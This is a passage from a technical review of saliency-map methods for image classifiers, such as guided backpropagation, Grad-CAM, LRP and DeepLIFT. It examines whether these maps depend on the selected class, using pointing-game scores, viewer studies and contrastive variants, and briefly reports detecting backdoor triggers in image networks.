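| Gradient saliency | 86.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 77.5 | 57.8 | 19.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 82.1 | 67.0 | 15.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 12.6 |
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.2 |

A map that ignores the class has the same highest point for every category in a photograph. If the photograph contains a dog and a bicycle that do not overlap, that point can hit at most one of them. The dog and the bicycle count as separate trials, so the map gets at most half of the trials right. Guided backpropagation beats always choosing the centre of the image by only 6 points on all photographs. Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation roughly doubles, from 10.8 points on all photographs to 21 on the difficult subset.

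The drops in score are harder to interpret because the objects in the difficult subset are also smaller. Always choosing the centre of the image scores 27 points lower on this subset, a larger drop than for any of the methods. Bounding boxes can also overlap, as when a person rides a horse, so a single point can score for both categories. A score of 53% could therefore come from a map that hardly changes between classes, but the score can't establish that it did.

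The two kinds of excitation backpropagation provide a cleaner comparison because they send signals back by the same rule. The contrastive version then subtracts a map for the opposite of the selected class. It scores 4.6 points higher on all photographs and 9.2 points higher on the difficult subset. Since small objects make the test harder for both versions, much of the extra advantage on the difficult subset probably comes from the subtraction.

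The gradient matches Grad-CAM on all photographs, but on the difficult subset it scores 7.6 points lower than Grad-CAM and 13.4 points higher than guided backpropagation. This suggests that the gradient map's highest point moves with the class to some extent, as expected from the measured differences between gradient maps.

These figures may not describe pixel-level maps, however, because Rebuffi and colleagues stopped the backward pass at various layers and reported the best one for each method. A gradient taken at a deep layer has passed through few of the layers that might blur the difference between two classes. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation scored 82.3% overall and 67.9% on the difficult subset, compared with 90.3% and 82.3% for Grad-CAM. The gap again widened on the difficult subset, but by less than on VGG-16.

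*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) argues that applying different methods at different layers skews the comparison, and evaluates them all at the same layers. It also addresses a more basic problem with the pointing game, which is that nobody knows which pixels a network used. A network that recognizes boats partly by the water around them, for example, should produce a map that includes water. The paper therefore controls which parts of the input can influence the output, so any attribution to the other parts is known to be wrong.

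The ordinary pointing game also tests only classes that are present in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues added absent classes by making maps for a network's five most probable classes. If a map stayed below a threshold everywhere, they treated the class as rejected, and correct rejections counted as hits. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for contrastive excitation backpropagation, which tended to highlight arbitrary regions for absent classes. Selvaraju and colleagues did not report results on this version for guided backpropagation, deconvolution or the plain gradient.

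### Asking viewers which class a map depicts

A numerical difference between two maps is of little use to a person who cannot see it. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could see such differences, using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two categories, such as a horse and a person. They made a map for one category and asked people which of the two it depicted.

The study used AlexNet and VGG-16, both further trained on the same collection. It used four kinds of map for each of 90 pairs of a photograph and a category, for a total of 360 pictures. Nine viewers judged each picture, drawn from 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Guessing would be right half the time.

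| Map | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution with Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

The paper gives the same figure for both combinations but calls Guided Grad-CAM the best of the four, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

Viewers did no better than chance with guided backpropagation, even though its pictures are the sharpest. If a picture looks the same for both categories, viewers will tend to name the more conspicuous object, so their accuracy depends on how often that object was the selected one. A score below 50% therefore does not mean that the pictures showed the wrong class. A map that ignored the class would give about 50% if every photograph had supplied both of its categories equally often.

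Selvaraju and colleagues infer from thin evidence that deconvolution is more class-discriminative than guided backpropagation. The 810 judgments for each kind of map covered only 90 pictures, and nine people looking at the same picture will often make the same mistake. If the pictures are treated as the independent cases, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so both methods are close to chance and the difference between them could easily be accidental.

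The improvement with Grad-CAM is more convincing, though viewers still got nearly four in ten pictures wrong. Multiplying the guided backpropagation image by the Grad-CAM map removes detail outside the region highlighted for the class. The extra information about the class therefore comes from Grad-CAM, while guided backpropagation supplies the outlines.

The study did not include the plain gradient. Results from the pointing game suggest that gradient maps for different classes differ partly in location, and repeating the study with these maps would show whether people can use that difference.

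In a second study, viewers compared a map from AlexNet with one from VGG-16 and rated which network seemed more reliable. Both networks had correctly predicted the same class, but VGG-16 was more accurate overall, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

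Viewers thus preferred the better network using the same kind of map from which they had failed to identify the class. This is possible because the map depends on the learned filters, which differ between the networks. But viewers may just have trusted the clearer picture. Including pictures from a VGG-16 with random weights would have tested this, because those pictures are also sharp.

### Returning the map to the network

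Zheng and colleagues propose a use for guided backpropagation maps that does not require the maps to be specific to a class. They interpret the map as the information the network used, so they feed it back in as if it were a photograph and check whether the network responds as it did to the original image. They call this measure key information sufficiency.

The map R first has to have the same range of values as the photograph x:

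R̃ = (R − min R) · (max x − min x) / (max R − min R) + min x

The measure then compares the inputs to the final layer. Let cᵢ be the contribution of unit i to the score of the predicted class, meaning its activation multiplied by its weight, and let cᵢ* be the contribution when the network receives R̃. The measure is

S = 1 − Σ |cᵢ* − cᵢ| / Σ |cᵢ|

S is 1 if the map produces the same contributions as the photograph, and negative if the total change is larger than the total of the original contributions, both summed as absolute values. For example, if the contributions change from (3, 1, −1) to (2, 1, 0), the total change is 2, the original total is 5, and S is 0.6. If they change to (−2, 0, 3) instead, the total change is 10 and S is −1.

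Zheng and colleagues applied the measure to a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 92.47%. They give the dataset as CIFAR-10 in the text and ImageNet in a caption, but the accuracy fits CIFAR-10. The values of S formed two groups, one above zero and one below. The network was right more often about photographs in the upper group, for which the map alone was enough to reproduce its response, than about those in the lower group.

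They compared this with a common procedure that keeps high-scoring pixels and removes the rest. When they removed pixels with below-average values, the result was only weakly related to whether the prediction was correct. Removing the pixels with the smallest absolute values worked better, but not as well as using the whole map. This makes sense if the map is a filtered photograph, because a negative value then represents a dark detail, not evidence against the class.

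The link with correct predictions suggests that the map contains something useful about how the network handled the photograph. The meaning of a low S is less clear. Zheng and colleagues object that removing pixels creates artifacts, but a guided backpropagation map is also unlike any photograph in the training data. The network may respond differently because the map's colours are strange, not because the map lacks information. Easy photographs may also have clearer edges, which would raise both S and the accuracy. Feeding in the output of an ordinary edge detector would help to separate these explanations.

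Zheng and colleagues also tested networks with backdoors, which an attacker creates by training a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. They used four kinds of attack, all with success rates above 99%, and the guided backpropagation maps correctly highlighted the triggers. With BadNet, which adds a distinctive pattern, and Dynamic, which also varies where the pattern appears, S fell mostly in the upper group, so the map of the trigger was enough to reproduce the network's response.

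With the other two attacks, S fell mostly in the lower group. InputAware makes a different trigger for each image, which does not work on other images, and WaNet slightly warps the whole image. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these triggers work only together with the rest of the image, so a map can mark the trigger correctly and still leave out other parts of the image that the attack depends on.

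## Methods that make the map depend on the selected neuron

Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals, and the z-plus version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) deletes negative weights. If those deletions are why the maps hardly depend on the selected neuron, restoring what was deleted should make them depend on it again. Several groups have tried this, mostly to get better maps, but their results also test whether the deletions are the cause.

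### Subtracting a map for the opposite class

Zhang and colleagues gave every class neuron an imaginary partner with the same weights but reversed signs. The partner of the "elephant" neuron stands for "non-elephant". They make an excitation map for each and subtract one from the other, so that units that matter equally to both cancel out. As before, let Zₗ be the matrix of z-plus shares for layer l. Let Nₙ be the shares for the top layer after its weights change sign. The contrastive map is then

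Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ₋₁ · (Zₙ − Nₙ) · eₖ

with negative values set to zero at the end. The rule is linear, so a single backward pass is enough.

In the earlier small network, the z-plus map for neuron A was (3.2, 0.8), although A depends only on the first pixel. A's shares at the hidden units are (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0). Its partner receives a positive contribution only from the second hidden unit, so its shares are (0, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the partner's shares from A's gives (0.4, −1, 0.6, 0), which becomes (0.8, −0.8) at the pixels. Setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.8, 0). The same steps for B give (0, 0.5). The cosine between the maps for A and B falls from 0.86 to 0 because the subtraction restores the negative contribution that the z-plus rule dropped.

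Zhang and colleagues also tried subtraction on deconvolution, which discards negative signals at every ReLU. If V is the signal that arrives at the first ReLU, the ordinary pass keeps max(V, 0) and the partner's pass keeps max(−V, 0). The difference between them is V, so subtraction recovers what the ordinary pass discards at that layer. On GoogLeNet, subtraction raised deconvolution's score on the difficult part of the pointing game from 49.4% to 67.7%.

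Subtracting the map made with reversed weights did not help gradient saliency. Reversing the weights only reverses the sign of the gradient, so the two magnitude maps are identical and their difference is blank. The explanation predicts this for a method that does not discard negative signals.

Subtraction also makes the maps worse at locating whole objects. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary version. Contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, because the rest cancels out.

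Gu and colleagues built contrastive LRP on the same idea:

R = max(0, R_target − R_opposite)

Gu and colleagues subtracted an opposite's map from the target's map and tried two kinds of opposite. One spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes, and the other reverses the neuron's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. LRP keeps the total relevance constant, so the two maps have the same total and need no rescaling before the subtraction. On photographs of zebras and elephants, including one with a herd of each, both versions picked out the animals of the target class, whereas ordinary LRP highlighted both species. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps do not make sense for every class and that closely related classes still get similar maps.

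### Eight neurons and a toyshop

Most of these remedies have been tested only on class neurons, although Zeiler and Fergus invented the deconvolution pictures to study hidden neurons. Gu and colleagues did test the eight hidden neurons from VGG-16's first fully connected layer whose LRP maps for a toyshop image were almost identical. They used only the version that reverses the weights, because the other neurons in a hidden layer do not represent the opposite of the selected one.

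The contrastive maps differed. Separate maps highlighted a toy lion, a gorilla, a monkey, an elephant's eye, a bird and a panda, and the last two both highlighted a tiger.

The removal test described earlier used patches taken from these maps, and covering a neuron's patch often lowered that neuron's activation the most. The test is convincing because it uses only the ordinary forward pass, so it does not depend on LRP being correct. It tests only the strongest point of each map, and the published results are for one photograph, though Gu and colleagues report similar results with other neurons and patch sizes. They also found that many active neurons shared the same map.

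### What subtraction leaves in place

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not fix the underlying problem, because the long chain of non-negative matrices below the top layer still converges. They found that contrastive LRP maps resemble the tiny difference between the ordinary LRP maps for a cat and a dog. They also expect contrastive excitation maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

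Every column of a z-plus matrix adds up to 1. If the chain had converged completely, all of its columns would be the same list c, and it would turn any signal d into c multiplied by the sum of d. In the contrastive methods, d is the difference between two lists with equal totals, so its sum is zero and the map would be blank. A contrastive map therefore comes entirely from the differences that remain between the chain's columns, and rescaling the map for display makes it visible however faint it is.

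A faint difference can still be informative. If the difference were only rounding error, the maps would not fall on the right animal, and covering the chosen patches would not affect the right neurons. In convolutional layers, convergence happens mostly within each position, so the relative strength of different regions can survive. The eight toyshop neurons are also directly above the convolutional layers, so their signals do not pass through another fully connected layer, which would mix the positions. A contrastive map can therefore show the right region even if the fine detail inside it would be the same for any neuron.

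*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) uses a competition between classes instead of subtraction. The method multiplies the gradient by the image for every class, and keeps a pixel in the selected class's map only if that class gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative one. Gupta and Arora started from a handwritten 3 that was visible in the maps for every digit, although the signs of the values depended on the digit. The map for "7" had positive values where a 7 would have ink and negative values where it would not.

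The competition forces maps for different classes to differ, since two classes cannot both have the highest score for a pixel. This difference is therefore weak evidence that the maps are informative. With random weights, each of 1,000 classes would have the highest score for only a few pixels in every thousand, so its map would be almost blank and the method would pass the reset test nearly by construction.

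### Starting from the probability

Simonyan and colleagues had started the backward pass from the class score instead of the softmax probability. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that people who ask why a network chose a class usually want to know why it did not choose another, so the other classes belong in the map. Let yₜ be the score for class t and pₜ its probability. The gradient of the probability is

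∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (∂yₜ/∂x − Σ αₛ · ∂yₛ/∂x)

where the sum runs over all the other classes s, and αₛ = pₛ/(1 − pₜ). Starting from the probability therefore subtracts the other classes' gradients, with the most weight on the strongest rivals.

If each class's gradient is the sum of a shared part c and its own part dₛ, as in the earlier discussion of mixtures, then c cancels exactly because the weights αₛ add up to 1. This leaves dₜ − Σ αₛdₛ. The shared part c does not affect the network's prediction.

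Wang and Wang report that removing that shared part makes almost no visible difference to gradient maps at the level of pixels, because the input image dominates such maps. The shared part is therefore probably not the main reason why the maps look alike. The result also fits the suggestion that gradient maps for different classes emphasize the same area and differ in details that viewers cannot see.

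The network does respond to those details. Wang and Wang tested nine networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, moving every colour value slightly in the direction given by the sign of each map. Following the gradient of the score raised the class score, and following the gradient of the probability raised both the probability and the accuracy, even though no value changed by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

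The effect is much easier to see in Grad-CAM maps. Wang and Wang tested a VGG-16 trained to recognize 200 bird species on photographs for which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two species were very similar, while the maps made from the probabilities highlighted different parts of the bird. When two classes have almost all the probability, raising one lowers the other by nearly the same amount, so one map is nearly the negative of the other and the two are bound to look different.

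Wang and Wang's blurring test is stronger evidence. They blurred everything except the pixels that counted in favour of the second species, then computed that species' share of the combined probability of the top two.

| Study | Before blurring | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

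The second row comes from Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They had to correct an equation to repeat the experiments, and they learned from Wang and Wang that the largest pixel change was 0.003, not the 0.001 printed in the original paper. They reproduced the main numerical patterns but not the look of the heat maps, which had much larger negative areas. They suspect the two teams displayed the maps differently.

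Eriksson and colleagues also point out that researchers had often started from the probability before, and that a map of the probability should do well on tests that measure the probability. More importantly, the advantage shrinks when the network is confident. In photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an average probability of 0.985. Blurring everything except the top class's positive pixels lowered that average to 0.981 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 with the new version. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when no other class has a high probability, the maps of the many other classes largely cancel out, leaving something close to the ordinary map.

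The argument requires the backward pass to be linear in its starting signal, and guided backpropagation is not. Starting guided backpropagation from the probability would only give it another dense mixture of weights, and most such mixtures produce nearly the same map.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, had already started LRP from the gradient of the softmax. They object that the first version of contrastive LRP penalizes all the other classes equally. Because LRP is linear, starting from the softmax gradient subtracts the other classes' maps in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6 and "elephant" 0.3. With 1,000 classes, an equal penalty gives the elephant 0.1% of the subtraction, while the softmax gradient gives it 0.3/0.4, or 75%. In their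 map for "spider web", the spider almost disappears. The method did poorly on objects that filled the image or formed only a minor part of it.

Sixt and colleagues' objection still applies to the softmax version. Its starting values also add up to zero, so a fully converged chain would again produce a blank map.

### Multiplying by a coarse class map

Grad-CAM avoids most of the chain by stopping at the last convolutional layer. If Aₖ is that layer's k-th feature map, P the number of positions in it and y the class score, the weights and the map that Selvaraju and colleagues compute are

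βₖ = (1/P) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = max(0, Σₖ βₖAₖ)

The method sets negative values to zero because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the selected object.

For VGG-16, L is a grid of 14 by 14 values, too coarse to show an ear or an eye. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged L by the guided backpropagation map G. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that G looked nearly the same for "boxer" and "tiger cat" on a photograph of both animals. If G is the same for both classes, then at any pixel the ratio of the two finished maps is

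(G · L_dog) / (G · L_cat) = L_dog / L_cat

All the information about the class therefore comes from the 196 values of L.

Selvaraju and colleagues write that the combined map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat's stripes, which matter for identifying that kind of cat. The map is weak evidence that the stripes matter. L can show that the network relied on the region around the cat, but the stripes come from G, which would probably include them even if the selected class were "boxer". A combined map of the same photograph for a cat breed without stripes would test the claim.

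Rebuffi and colleagues explain why Grad-CAM gives meaningless maps at earlier layers. It applies the same weights βₖ at every position, so only differences in the feature maps can separate a dog from a cat. Some feature maps in the last convolutional layer respond mainly to dogs or mainly to cats, but earlier ones often respond to both. Grad-CAM therefore relies on class-specific features, which makes it less useful for the middle-layer neurons that deconvolution was meant to explain.

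### Adjusting the network before making the map

Rebuffi and colleagues' own remedy, meta-saliency, changes the weights first. It takes one small training step toward the selected class k and makes the map in the adjusted network:

θ′ = θ − η · ∂ℓₖ/∂θ

Here θ stands for all the weights, ℓₖ is the network's error if k is taken as the correct answer, and η is the step size, which they set to 0.001. Any backward method can then run on the new weights, though this takes one extra forward and backward pass.

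The selected class normally affects the map only through the selector e. In meta-saliency, it also changes the network's weights, which in turn changes the ReLU masks and pooling switches in the bottleneck information r. This brought the correlation between the maps for the most and least probable classes closer to zero for nearly every method that Rebuffi and colleagues tested.

The improvement may come mainly from one of the two maps turning into noise, which lowers their correlation without giving a viewer any information about the neuron. Rebuffi and colleagues expected a step toward a class that is absent from the photograph to destroy the information in its map, and in their example the map for "black widow spider" did look more random. For a class that the network already considers nearly certain, ℓₖ is close to zero and the step barely changes anything. For the least probable class,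 the error and the step are both large. Each map also describes a slightly different network from the one under study.

### Letting positive and negative signals mix

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) for reasons unrelated to neuron selectivity. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the image with its response to a reference input, such as a blank or blurred image, and divides the difference in the score among the pixels. This lets a signal pass through units where the gradient is zero.

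DeepLIFT keeps separate accounts of positive and negative signals, r⁺ and r⁻, but each account feeds the other. With W⁺ and W⁻ for a layer's positive and negative weights, the positive signal at units whose activation is above the reference is

W⁺ᵀr⁺ + W⁻ᵀr⁻

The second term lets a negative signal pass through a negative weight and arrive as a positive one.

As noted earlier, DeepLIFT's maps converged only after Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange. With positive signals passing only through positive weights and negative signals only through negative ones, the maps converged about as fast as those of the z-plus rule. (In the first layers of ResNet-50, numerical instability made the result unusable.)

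One of the small matrices used earlier, with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), shows the effect. Its two columns stay at right angles however many layers there are. Replacing the −1 with 0 gives rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and after three layers the columns are (1, 3) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.95 between them.

Comparing the two versions of DeepLIFT is the best-controlled test of the diagnosis, because they differ only in whether the signals can mix. Subtraction, by contrast, restores negative values at the top layer and leaves the rest of the chain unchanged.

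However, DeepLIFT's maps can be hard to read. Gupta and Arora note that when the reference is zero and a ReLU network has no bias terms, one version of DeepLIFT gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the image. The map then depends on the selected class only through the gradient, and multiplying by the image makes the photograph's outline visible whichever class is selected.

### Building an image for the neuron

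Activation maximization does without the photograph altogether. Leaving out the penalty on large pixel values, each step adds a small multiple of the gradient map to the current image:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + η · φ†(e, rᵢ)

where rᵢ contains the masks and switches that the network records for xᵢ. As noted earlier, Mahendran and Vedaldi exempt this process from their criticism because it starts from random noise and updates r at every step. After the first step, rᵢ depends on e as well, because e helped to produce the image it came from. The neuron thus influences the result through both arguments.

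This does not guarantee a picture that people can interpret. The altered panda image that VGG-16 classified as a busby still looked like a panda, and Wang and Wang's pixel changes raised a class's probability without visibly altering the photograph. So an image can strongly excite a neuron for reasons that no viewer could see. The penalty discourages some such images, so the final picture reflects both the neuron and the choice of penalty.

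Springenberg and colleagues argued that a high-layer neuron responds to patterns too varied for one image to represent. Activation maximization produces one image per run, so its result may be incomplete. A different starting image might also lead to a different pattern. Running the method from several starting images for each neuron would show how much the result depends on the start.

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that images built from noise describe the network in general and do not explain its response to a particular photograph. Such images cannot show which part of a photograph caused a given activation, which is what Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know. One can find that part by covering areas of the photograph and measuring the neuron again, as Gu and colleagues did with the toyshop.
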